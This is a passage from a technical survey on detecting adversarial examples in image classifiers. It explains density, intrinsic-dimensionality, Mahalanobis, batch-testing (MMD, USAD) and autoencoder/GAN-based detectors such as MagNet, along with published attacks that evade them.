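$$\hat{K}(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

A low total suggests that the input is adversarial. With $\sigma = 1$, a training image at distance 1 adds 0.37 to the total, one at distance 2 adds 0.018 and one at distance 3 adds about 0.0001, so the total depends almost entirely on close neighbours. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how near a neighbour must be to count as close. If it is too small, even clean inputs get low totals, and if it is too large, different inputs get similar totals.

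Feinman and colleagues expected the density score to miss some attacks. An attack moves an image from its true class towards the wrong one. Density works well if the image stops far from the wrong class's training images, but looks normal if the image ends up close to them. For those cases, they added a second score, dropout uncertainty. They ran the classifier 50 times, switching off a random set of its units each time, and measured how much the predictions varied. The variation should be high near a decision boundary. Both scores could miss an image that is close to the wrong class but far from any boundary.

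The density and uncertainty scores complemented each other. When Feinman and colleagues ran the basic iterative method on CIFAR-10 well past the point where the label flipped, density fell below that of the original image in 98.8% of cases, but uncertainty rose in only 4.0%. When they stopped the attack at the flip, the figures were 76.4% and 83.4%. A logistic regression on both scores had an overall AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.902 on SVHN and 0.855 on CIFAR-10. The unaltered class in these tests included images with random noise as large as the attack's changes, so the detector couldn't succeed just by detecting altered pixels. However, it was trained on the same kinds of attack used in the test.

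Carlini and Wagner found that kernel density detected their attack on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, and that an attacker who knew the detector could evade it on MNIST too.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two points can have the same local density even when the data around them has a very different shape. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) describe a normal point and an adversarial one with the same kernel density, the same number of neighbours and the same average distance to them. They proposed measuring how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the point.

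The idea comes from the volume of a ball. In $m$ dimensions, volume grows as $r^m$, so doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4 and doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 1,024. If data points fill the space evenly, the number of neighbours within a given distance grows in the same way, and one can work backwards from the distances to the dimension. Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the distances from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours, in increasing order. The estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is

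$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

If an input has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 4/4 are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their average is −0.592, so the estimate is about 1.7. (Points along a line would give evenly spaced distances like these, and with many neighbours the estimate would approach 1.) If the distances are 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the average logarithm is −0.118 and the estimate is about 8.5. The farthest neighbour is at distance 4 in both cases, but in the second nearly all of the neighbours are almost that far away, as they would be in a space with many dimensions.

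Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because an attack can change every coordinate of an example and so move it off the low-dimensional surface on which clean examples lie. The example's neighbours would then come from several such surfaces, which together span more dimensions.

The LID detector compares each input with a random group of 100 clean training images, finds its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours among them, and computes one LID estimate for each layer. A logistic regression trained on clean, noisy and adversarial images combines the estimates. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 0.989 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.998 for the long version of the basic iterative method, but only about 0.82 for the one-step gradient attack and for the iterative attack that stopped once the predicted label changed. A detector trained only on the one-step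 attack had an AUROC of 0.933 on Carlini–Wagner.

In the CIFAR-10 network, LID separated adversarial from clean examples only in the last few layers, and most clearly in the softmax output. The detector therefore depends partly on the same probabilities that a confidence-based detector uses, as well as on hidden features.

Ma and colleagues also tried to evade the detector by adding an LID penalty to the Carlini–Wagner objective. The attack failed on 95.7% to 100% of images, depending on the dataset, even when the detector used only one layer. This is weak evidence of security, because the gradient of the penalty changes abruptly whenever one training image replaces another among the nearest neighbours, and the search may have got stuck. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, took a much simpler approach and found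 LID ineffective on adversarial examples that they had crafted against a different network.

### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density and LID both need a stock of training features to compare against. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced it with a short description of each class: the mean $\mu_c$ of its features, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all the classes, which records how features vary around their class means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class,

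$$d^2(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c).$$

The inverse matrix makes a deviation count for more in directions where clean examples vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25, so $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(4, 0.25)$. An input that deviates from the class mean by (2, 0) has a squared distance of $2^2/4 = 1$, while one that deviates by (1, 1) has a squared distance of $1/4 + 1/0.25 = 4.25$. The second input is closer to the mean in a straight line (1.41 against 2) but much more unusual, because clean examples rarely differ from the mean that much in the second feature.

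This amounts to assuming that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues justified the assumption by noting that a classifier built from such distributions has the same mathematical form as a softmax classifier. That doesn't prove that a trained network's features are Gaussian, but they also found that choosing the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the network's own output. The distributions are a generative model in the statistical sense, but they model features rather than images, so the detector can't rebuild an input.

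The full method adds two steps. At each layer, it first nudges the input slightly to bring its features closer to the nearest class. In the experiments, this tended to reduce the distance more for clean inputs than for unusual ones. A logistic regression then combines the distances from all the layers. The nearest class at a given layer may differ from the predicted class, so the score measures how unusual the features are but not whether they agree with the predicted label.

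Lee and colleagues compared the three approaches on fixed attacks. The kernel-density detector in their comparison also used the maximum softmax probability. The table shows AUROC values for a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. DeepFool is an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary. In the last two columns, the detector was trained only on FGSM.

| Detector | FGSM | Basic iterative | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Basic iterative, trained on FGSM | Carlini–Wagner, trained on FGSM |
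|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and confidence | 0.812 | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.559 | 0.162 | 0.563 |
| LID | 0.997 | 0.963 | 0.885 | 0.822 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 | 0.989 | 0.939 |

Mahalanobis distance was the best of the three on every attack. Training only on FGSM lowered its score only slightly on the other attacks, except on DeepFool, where it fell to 0.781. A score of 0.162 means the detector usually rated attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. It had probably learned from FGSM that attacks lower confidence, whereas the iterative attack raises it.

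The results vary a lot between experiments. LID's AUROC for Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10 was 0.989 in Ma and colleagues' test and 0.822 in this one, which used a different network and may have used different attack settings. Anyone choosing a detector should therefore test it on their own classifier. In the form that produced these results, all three methods also need adversarial examples to set their weights, so they are in part trained detectors. They output only a number, but sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can sometimes name, may help people interpret it.

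### Testing a group of inputs

A small shift in the features may be impossible to recognise in one image but clear across fifty, which is the case for a batch test (in statistics, a two-sample test). The usual measure of how far the queries differ from the clean reference set is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel $\kappa$, a function that gives a pair of inputs a similarity, here between 0 and 1. If $x$ and $x'$ are independent clean examples, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent queries, then

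$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x, y)].$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the average similarity within the clean set, plus the average within the queries, minus twice the average between the two groups. If these averages are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.69, the result is 0.02. It would be 0 if the groups came from the same distribution. The name comes from an equivalent description, in which the kernel places every input in a high-dimensional space and MMD is the distance between the two groups' average positions.

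With a suitable kernel, MMD can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, but early tests failed to tell adversarial from clean data. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, attributed this to how people had used the test. They replaced the standard Gaussian kernel with one based on a deep network, tuned it to maximise the test's power (the probability that it flags a group from a different distribution), and used the wild bootstrap, a resampling method that allows for dependence between adversarial examples. With these changes, the test detected adversarial data.

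The permutation threshold gives such tests something that the single-input detectors lack, a guaranteed limit on false alarms. If the queries are clean, shuffling them together with the reference images makes no difference to the distribution of the statistic, so the original value is equally likely to have any rank among the shuffled ones. With $R$ shuffles, the test raises an alarm if

$$\frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled values at least as large as the original}\}}{R + 1} \le \alpha.$$

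For $R = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the test raises an alarm when at most four shuffled values equal or exceed the original, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5/101, or just under 5%. This bound holds for any statistic and any number of inputs, provided the clean queries and the reference set are independent samples from the same distribution. Limiting the false alarm probability to 0.1% would require at least 999 shuffles.

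Even so, a service that receives a million images a day would have 20,000 groups of 50 to test. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test could raise nearly 1,000 false alarms a day, each leaving 50 images to check.

### USAD

Zhou and colleagues wanted these tests to work on small groups of inputs, since a defender can't always wait for a hundred queries. They found that the power of Gao and colleagues' MMD test, using the classifier's hidden features, fell from 91% with 100 adversarial examples to 78% with 50 and 59% with 20. They argue that MMD mainly measures a shift in the features' average position, while attacks also change how widely the features spread and how they respond to noise. In their data, clean and adversarial groups had clearly different variances but largely overlapping MMD values. Their method, USAD (uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection), therefore combines two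 other statistics.

The first, variance discrepancy (VD), compares the spread of the two groups. For a group $Z$ and a kernel $\ell$ on the hidden features, the variance is the average similarity of an input to itself minus the average similarity between different inputs:

$$V(Z) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(z, z)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(z, z')], \qquad \mathrm{VD} = \big(V(X) - V(Y)\big)^2.$$

The Gaussian kernel that Zhou and colleagues used gives every input a similarity of 1 to itself. In the earlier example, the clean variance is therefore $1 - 0.60 = 0.40$, the query variance is $1 - 0.80 = 0.20$, and VD is $(0.40 - 0.20)^2 = 0.04$. VD squares the difference because an attack may make the features either more or less spread out.

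VD is closer to MMD than this explanation suggests. With a Gaussian kernel, the variance is one minus the squared length of the group's average position, so two groups with the same average position also have the same variance. Given enough data, an MMD test with the same kernel would detect anything that VD detects. VD's advantage on small groups more likely comes from estimating only one number per group, a benefit Zhou and colleagues also mention.

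The second statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), measures local instability:

1. Make 200 copies of each image and add slight Gaussian noise to each copy, with a standard deviation of 1/255.
2. Run the classifier on the copies and record their hidden features.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of those features, which shows how far, and in which directions, noise moves them.
4. Apply the MMD formula to the covariance matrices of the two groups, using a kernel that measures how similar two matrices are.

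Zhou and colleagues used a two-dimensional toy classifier to check that VD and PCD respond to different properties of the queries. Increasing the spread of the queries raised VD from 0.004 to 0.218, while PCD stayed at zero. When they moved the queries closer to the decision boundary, PCD rose from zero to 1.64 and VD stayed at about 0.003.

USAD combines the two statistics into a vector $T = (\mathrm{VD}, \mathrm{PCD})^\top$ and computes $T^\top \hat{\Sigma}_A^{-1} T$, where $\hat{\Sigma}_A$ is their estimated covariance matrix when both groups are clean. This gives less weight to a noisy statistic and avoids counting shared evidence twice. A permutation test then sets the threshold.

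The table gives the power of each test at $\alpha = 0.05$ against PGD with a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. MMD-DUAL, the strongest of the earlier methods on ten queries, combines several kernels.

| Test | 10 queries, fixed attack | 50 queries, fixed attack | 10 queries, adaptive attack | 50 queries, 80% of them clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' MMD | 0.292 | 0.832 | not tested | 0.052 |
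| MMD-DUAL | 0.752 | 1.000 | not tested | 0.068 |
| VD alone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.778 |
| PCD alone | 0.486 | 1.000 | 0.388 | 0.066 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.818 | 0.350 |

USAD's detection of every group of ten is a large improvement, though all ten queries in those groups were adversarial. USAD also did well on attacks that had defeated other feature methods. When Zhou and colleagues used three other networks to create the adversarial examples, USAD still detected every group of 50, while the power of Gao and colleagues' test against AutoAttack fell from 0.995 to below 0.4. Smaller changes are harder to detect. With a budget of 1/255 and 50 queries, USAD's power ranged from 0.219 for the basic iterative method to 0.810 for FGSM.

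On the fixed attacks, VD alone did nearly as well as USAD in most of the CIFAR-10 tests, and it was much faster. A test of 50 queries took 0.016 seconds with VD and 0.132 with USAD on CIFAR-10, and 0.015 seconds with VD and 0.772 with USAD on ImageNet. USAD takes longer because PCD has to process all the noisy copies. One exception to VD's strong results was on a vision transformer, where its power against FGSM at 8/255 was only 0.643, while PCD detected every group.

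### Groups that are mostly clean

Real traffic would rarely consist only of attacks. With 50 queries, USAD's power was 0.900 when 60% of them were clean but fell to 0.350 when 80% were clean, while VD alone reached 0.778. PCD had almost no power at 80%, so including it mostly added noise. In another test, adding MMD as a third statistic also reduced power, from 0.769 to 0.611 at a budget of 1/255. Combining statistics protects against the failure of any one of them, but it reduces power when a single statistic would have been enough.

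Larger groups help, up to a point. Zhou and colleagues kept the reference set at 100 clean images and raised the PGD budget to 8/255:

| Share of queries that are adversarial | USAD's power, 50 queries | USAD's power, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.961 |
| 5% | 0.150 | 0.396 |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.111 |

At 2%, a group of 50 contains one adversarial example, and the test flagged such groups no more often than its permitted false-alarm rate. If attacks make up one in ten thousand inputs and arrive independently, nearly every group will contain at most one, and USAD would add almost nothing. USAD is better suited to detecting an attacker who sends many adversarial queries close together.

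In theory, 1,000 queries didn't help more because power depends on the effective sample size $nm/(n+m)$, where $n$ is the number of reference images and $m$ the number of queries. For $n = 100$, this is 33 with 50 queries and 91 with 1,000. It can never exceed 100, so a defender who wants more power also needs a larger reference set. Zhou and colleagues also show that halving the adversarial share requires about four times the effective sample size. By that rule, matching the 0.650 power at a share of 2% instead of 10% would take 25 times the effective sample size, or about 1,700 reference images and 1,700 queries.

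### USAD against an attacker who knows it

Zhou and colleagues' main adaptive attack used PGD to raise the classifier's loss while lowering the test statistic. It cut VD's power on ten queries from 1.000 to 0.186, but USAD still had a power of 0.818 and detected every group of 30 or more. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can restore a normal spread fairly easily, but will find it harder to reduce the instability PCD measures while still fooling the classifier.

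The attack was not strong. All the iterative attacks in the main experiments took only five steps, and the adaptive objective summed the classifier's loss over all the images but subtracted the statistic only once, with no adjustable weight. VD cannot exceed 1 with a Gaussian kernel, so the classifier's loss could easily dominate the objective in the attack on VD.

A second test supports this concern. Zhou and colleagues ran an adaptive Carlini–Wagner attack with 200 steps per image, and USAD's detection rate on groups of 50 queries fell to 44.8%, even though every query was adversarial. PFD, a recent detector that judges one image at a time, caught none of the images altered to evade it. The changes used against USAD were also tiny, with an average ℓ2 size of 0.072, compared with 0.87 for changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255. An attacker willing to make larger changes might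 evade USAD more often.

### What a group alarm leaves open

After a group of inputs triggers an alarm, a defender still has to find the adversarial ones. Zhou and colleagues show that one can split VD and PCD into a contribution from each query and inspect the largest contributors first. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover that ranking, and they did not measure how often it picks out the right images. They suggest running a single-input detector on the flagged group, which reintroduces that detector's errors. Finding individual inputs matters less when the defender only needs to judge the group as a whole. In a small experiment on 65 videos, USAD compared 40-frame clips and detected 81.5% of the attacked ones, with no false alarms.

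Zhou and colleagues measured how often a harmless change in the data triggers an alarm by testing on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean images meant to resemble CIFAR-10. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, VD flagged 9.75% of the clean groups and PCD flagged 7.77%. With the thresholds raised until only 1% of these groups triggered an alarm, both statistics still detected more than 99% of groups attacked by PGD at 4/255. Raising the thresholds this way works if the defender already has examples of the harmless change and the attack causes a much larger one. CIFAR-10.1 differs only mildly from CIFAR-10, and a new camera or a change in the service's users could alter the features far more.

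## Detectors that use the reconstruction error of autoencoders and GANs

An autoencoder trained only on clean examples should produce outputs on or near the data manifold for any input. Its reconstruction error then approximates the input's distance from the manifold, so a high error suggests an attack. The defender doesn't need adversarial examples to train the autoencoder.

This works only if the attack moves the input off the manifold. Suppose every input has two coordinates, all clean examples lie on the line y = x, and a perfect autoencoder moves each input to the nearest point on that line. It encodes (a, b) as the average m = (a + b)/2 and decodes the average as (m, m). The table shows three ways of changing the clean example (1, 1):

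| Changed to | Size of the change (ℓ2) | Rebuilt as | Reconstruction error (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.3, 0.7) | 0.42 | (1, 1) | 0.42 |
| (1.4, 1.0) | 0.40 | (1.2, 1.2) | 0.28 |
| (1.3, 1.3) | 0.42 | (1.3, 1.3) | 0 |

The error equals the part of the change that is perpendicular to the line. The first and last changes are equally large, but the last one produces no error.

The last change could still be an attack. If the classifier's boundary is in the wrong place, the classifier may mislabel (1.3, 1.3) even though a person would give it the same label as (1, 1). The MagNet paper, which introduced the best-known detector of this kind, excludes such cases by defining adversarial examples as inputs that do not occur naturally. It treats mistakes on natural inputs as ordinary test errors. This definition makes the manifold assumption look safer than it is, because an attacker benefits from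 either kind of mistake.

Real autoencoders also rebuild clean examples imperfectly, so the threshold has to allow for some error. If clean errors reach 0.1 in the example above, an attack can move an input 0.1 off the line without being detected. An autoencoder trained on clean examples can still rebuild other inputs well, and one that had learned to copy its input would have no error on any of them.

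### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, combined detectors with a "reformer" that tries to repair the inputs they let through. MagNet leaves the classifier unchanged and reads only its final output. It works as follows:

1. Train autoencoders on clean images to minimise the squared difference between each image and its rebuilt version. For CIFAR-10, add slight random noise to the images during training.
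2. Rebuild the incoming image and measure the reconstruction error. Reject the image if the error is above a threshold.
3. Run the classifier on the original and on the rebuilt image. Reject the image if the two predictions differ too much.
4. If no detector has rejected the image, give the classifier the rebuilt version and use its answer.

The reconstruction error is $E(x) = \|x - \mathrm{ae}(x)\|_p$, where $\mathrm{ae}(x)$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the image $x$ and $p$ is 1 or 2. The ℓ1 error sums the absolute pixel differences, so it responds more to small errors spread over many pixels, while the ℓ2 error responds more to a few large ones. If 100 pixels are each off by 0.01, the ℓ1 error is 1.0 and the ℓ2 error is 0.1. If one pixel is off by 0.5, both are 0.5. Meng and Chen used one detector of each type on MNIST, each with a false positive rate of at most 0.1% on validation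 images.

Step 3 is there for attacks that leave a small reconstruction error. It resembles feature squeezing with an autoencoder as the squeezer, but it compares the predictions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For predictions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = (P+Q)/2$, this is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical predictions and at most 0.69. The classifier confidently calls the earlier cat a dog, with probabilities (0.005, 0.99, 0.005). If rebuilding the image changes them to (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), the divergence is 0.54. If rebuilding the clean cat image changes its probabilities from (0.94, 0.04, 0.02) to (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), the divergence is only 0.003.

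When a classifier is very confident, reconstruction can change its logits substantially while barely changing its softmax probabilities. For example, if the winning class leads its only rival by 20 logits before reconstruction and by 8 afterwards, its probability exceeds 0.999 both times, so the divergence is almost zero. Meng and Chen therefore divided the logits by a temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 10, the two probabilities become 0.88 and 0.69. Low temperatures worked better on low-confidence attacks and high temperatures on high-confidence ones, so the CIFAR-10 version used two divergence detectors, with temperatures of 10 and 40, along with one ℓ1 error detector.

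The table shows the percentage of images that each system handled correctly. An adversarial image counts as handled correctly if a detector rejects it or the classifier gives the right label after reconstruction, so 100% minus this figure is the undetected rate. The FGSM budgets are 0.01 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10.

| Images | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
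|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.4 | 99.1 | 90.6 | 86.8 |
| FGSM | 91.1 | 100.0 | 40.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepFool | 19.1 | 99.4 | 4.5 | 93.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 83.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ0 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 |

MagNet's perfect score against FGSM on MNIST means little, because the attack used perturbations limited to 0.01 instead of the usual 0.3 and failed on 91% of images even without a defence. The Carlini–Wagner results are more impressive, since that attack always fooled the undefended classifier and MagNet had not been trained on any attacks. On CIFAR-10, MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images by nearly four percentage points.

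When Meng and Chen raised the confidence setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the adversarial images moved farther from the clean ones, so the detectors caught more of them but the reformer repaired fewer. Performance on CIFAR-10 dipped at medium confidence, where neither the detectors nor the reformer worked at their best, but stayed above 80%.

The CIFAR-10 autoencoder probably had not learned much of a manifold. It has no bottleneck, which makes it closer to a mild noise filter. Each hidden layer has three filters and keeps the image's full resolution, so it holds as many numbers as the image itself.

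Meng and Chen accepted that MagNet would fail against an attacker who had its parameters, so they aimed to resist an attacker who knew the design and training data but not the trained autoencoders. They trained eight autoencoders together, with a loss term that rewarded differences between their outputs, and picked one at random as the reformer. They tested this without the detectors, attacking one autoencoder at a time. Accuracy was about 0% when MagNet used the autoencoder under attack, above 90% when it used another, and about 81% when it chose at random.

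The 81% is roughly what a seven-in-eight chance of a 92% result would give. If MagNet picked an autoencoder at random for each query, an attacker who sent the same image ten times would have a 74% chance of reaching the vulnerable one at least once. Meng and Chen also didn't test an attack on all eight autoencoders together.

### Two attacks that broke MagNet

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran that kind of attack within months. They kept to the level of knowledge that Meng and Chen had allowed the attacker, so they trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for images that would fool all of them:

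$$\min_{x'} \ \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\, 0\big).$$

Here $R_j$ is a local reformer, $D_j$ is a local detector's score, and $\tau_j$ is its threshold. $\ell$ is the usual Carlini–Wagner loss, computed on the reconstructed image. The last term is zero once every local detector accepts the image. To help the attack transfer, they made the local detectors stricter than the defender's, with false positive rates of 1%.

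| Dataset | Classifier | Attack success | Average change (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Undefended | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

MagNet forced the attacker to make changes 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 changes were still small, with about a quarter of the ℓ2 norm of an 8/255 change to every pixel value.

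Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, which uses a GAN's generator to clean images before classification. Their attack succeeded every time on both datasets, and the cleaned images were about 35% farther from the originals than the adversarial images were. The attack found changes that the generator amplified instead of moving the images back to the manifold.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) report in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* that an attacker can get past MagNet without knowing about it. The same group, which had earlier found LID ineffective on transferred attacks, attacked the undefended classifier with the elastic-net attack (EAD). EAD adds an ℓ1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner objective. At each step, it resets small pixel changes to zero and shrinks the rest, which concentrates the changes on the pixels that matter most. About 90% of the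 resulting images got past MagNet on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack.

The comparison isn't entirely fair because EAD made larger changes to the images, which may explain part of its success. Its average ℓ2 change was 2.80 on MNIST and 0.81 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.48 and 0.13 for Carlini–Wagner. Lu and colleagues also couldn't reproduce MagNet's published performance with the autoencoders they trained. In their tests, Carlini–Wagner had a 52% success rate on CIFAR-10, while Meng and Chen's results imply 20% or less.

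Lu and colleagues then tried to strengthen MagNet. On MNIST, adding the two divergence detectors cut EAD's best success rate from 90% to 56% but also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.4 percentage points. Using 256 filters per layer instead of 3 helped against Carlini–Wagner but raised EAD's success rate to 94% on both datasets, possibly because a more flexible autoencoder can reproduce the attacker's changes along with the rest of the image.

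Attackers can also raise the reconstruction error to evade some detectors of AI-generated images, which treat a low error as a sign of a fake. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) found that imperceptible changes could make fakes pass as real in this way, and that the changes transferred between detectors.

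### From pixels to hidden features

A small attack may add less to the pixel error than ordinary reconstruction flaws do. The same change can grow as it passes through the classifier. If each of ten layers stretched it by a factor of 1.5, it would end up about 58 times as large. Many later methods therefore compare hidden features, even though people can't inspect these as easily as two images.

In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) trained a separate autoencoder for each of several layers, using activations from clean examples. They recorded the reconstruction error to measure movement off the manifold, and the length of the autoencoder's code to measure movement within it. Larger attacks increased the error more than the code length, and the error was also more useful for detection. FGSM examples were easy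 to detect in early layers. DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and PGD examples stayed close to the clean ones for several layers and stood out only near the end of the network.

These results support the manifold argument, but code length is a poor measure of movement along the manifold. In the two-dimensional example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the codes 1 and −1, so an attack could move an input from one to the other without changing the code's length. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) uses both the shift in the code and the reconstruction error as evidence. It studies an attack that interpolates between the codes of a variational autoencoder, and finds that clean and attacked features overlap heavily unless they are compared on these two quantities.

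Other detectors rebuild only part of the image, using a masked autoencoder that hides random patches and predicts them from the rest. *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder* (2023) uses the prediction error on the hidden patches both to detect adversarial images and to repair them. *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) gives the original and rebuilt images to a vision transformer and compares their attention maps, which record how strongly each patch draws on the others, and the summary vectors from which the transformer makes its predictions. It flags the image if the ℓ2 distance in either comparison is unusually large.

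ViTGuard trains only on clean images. Sun and colleagues tested it against nine attacks on three datasets, alongside six general detectors and one for adversarial patches. The better of ViTGuard's two comparisons had an AUROC close to or equal to 1. They also found that the deep layers usually used by detectors for convolutional networks are not always the best choice for transformers.

### A GAN that knows the predicted class

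A single GAN has to model every class at once. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained one whose generator $G$ takes a class label along with a random code $z$. Its discriminator gives two outputs, the probability $D(x)$ that an image is real and a probability $p_D(c \mid x)$ for each class. If the classifier labels an input $x$ as class $\hat{c}$, the detector has three scores:

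$$S_R = D(x), \qquad S_C = p_D(\hat{c} \mid x), \qquad S_g = \min_z \|x - G(z \mid \hat{c})\|^2.$$

The first two should be low for an adversarial example. The third, the reconstruction error under the predicted class, should be high. If an attack makes the classifier classify a 6 as a 7, the generator can only generate 7s, none of which match the image. Finding the best code takes about 300 gradient steps on MNIST, whereas the discriminator needs only one pass.

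Wang and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve only up to a false positive rate of 20%, so a perfect detector scores 0.2 and random guessing scores 0.02. Dividing the area by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over that range. All the attacks in the table were fixed, and the Carlini–Wagner attack raised the probability of its target class above 90%. The noise test comes from *The Odds are Odd*.

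| Detector | MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's reconstruction error | 0.153 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Discriminator's two scores | 0.192 | 0.188 | 0.182 |
| All three scores | 0.192 | 0.180 | 0.162 |
| Discriminator on first-layer features | 0.190 | 0.181 | 0.177 |
| f-AnoGAN (a GAN without class labels) | 0.098 | 0.058 | 0.057 |
| Kernel density | 0.189 | 0.053 | 0.164 |
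| Mahalanobis distance | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.178 |
| Noise test | 0.062 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| SID (compares two classifiers) | 0.158 | 0.149 | 0.139 |
| ADA (Gaussian mixtures on several layers) | 0.172 | 0.159 | 0.178 |

The method beat every baseline, but reconstruction wasn't the reason. On CIFAR-10, the reconstruction error detected adversarial images no better than chance, because the generator couldn't reconstruct even clean images well. Including the error made the combined detector worse. Reconstruction also took 12.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.002 for the discriminator. A better generator, perhaps a diffusion model, might make the error more useful. When Wang and colleagues used an image-to-image network instead of searching for a latent code, the reconstruction error on attacked CIFAR-10 images fell by about 90%.

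$S_C$ is the probability that a second classifier assigns to the first one's answer, so the successful version of the detector partly checks whether two classifiers agree. This may also explain why it worked slightly better on pixels than on first-layer features, while Wójcik and colleagues found the deepest layers most useful. In pixel space, a cat misclassified as a dog still looks like a cat, and a model given the predicted label can use that mismatch, as Qin and colleagues' capsule detector does. Deeper in the network, the attack has already made the features look more like those of a dog. An autoencoder that isn't given the label can't use the mismatch, so it needs the deeper layers, where the change has grown large enough to stand out.

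Wang and colleagues also tested an attack that targeted the discriminator along with the classifier. With no limit on the size of the changes, the attack evaded detection on every image, but it needed larger changes than fooling the classifier alone. The attack objective printed in the paper lowers the discriminator's scores, which should make an image look more suspicious. This is probably a misprint, but if they ran the attack as printed, the detector is weaker than their results with limited changes suggest.

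### Pixel and frequency autoencoders for transferred attacks

A detector trained on attacks made against one classifier, and on that classifier's activations, may miss attacks transferred from a different network. In *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2023; not the group behind the MMD test) tried to reduce this dependence with variational autoencoders trained on clean images.

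One version rebuilds the pixels. The other uses a Fourier transform to split the image into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position), then rebuilds the amplitudes with one autoencoder and the phases with another. It can combine the rebuilt amplitudes with the original phases, or the rebuilt phases with the original amplitudes, and turn the result back into an image. In each case, the detector runs a network on the image before and after reconstruction and computes the difference between the activations at layer $l$, $\|M_l(x_{\text{rebuilt}}) - M_l(x)\|$. A small trained detector turns these differences into a score. MagNet needed only clean examples, but training this small detector also requires adversarial ones.

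The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over six detectors, each trained on a different attack. The first column uses attacks made on the protected classifier, and the others use attacks transferred from one or two other networks. Some of those networks had "robust" training, meaning they were trained on adversarial examples. The two reconstruction methods shown take their activations from a network other than the protected classifier.

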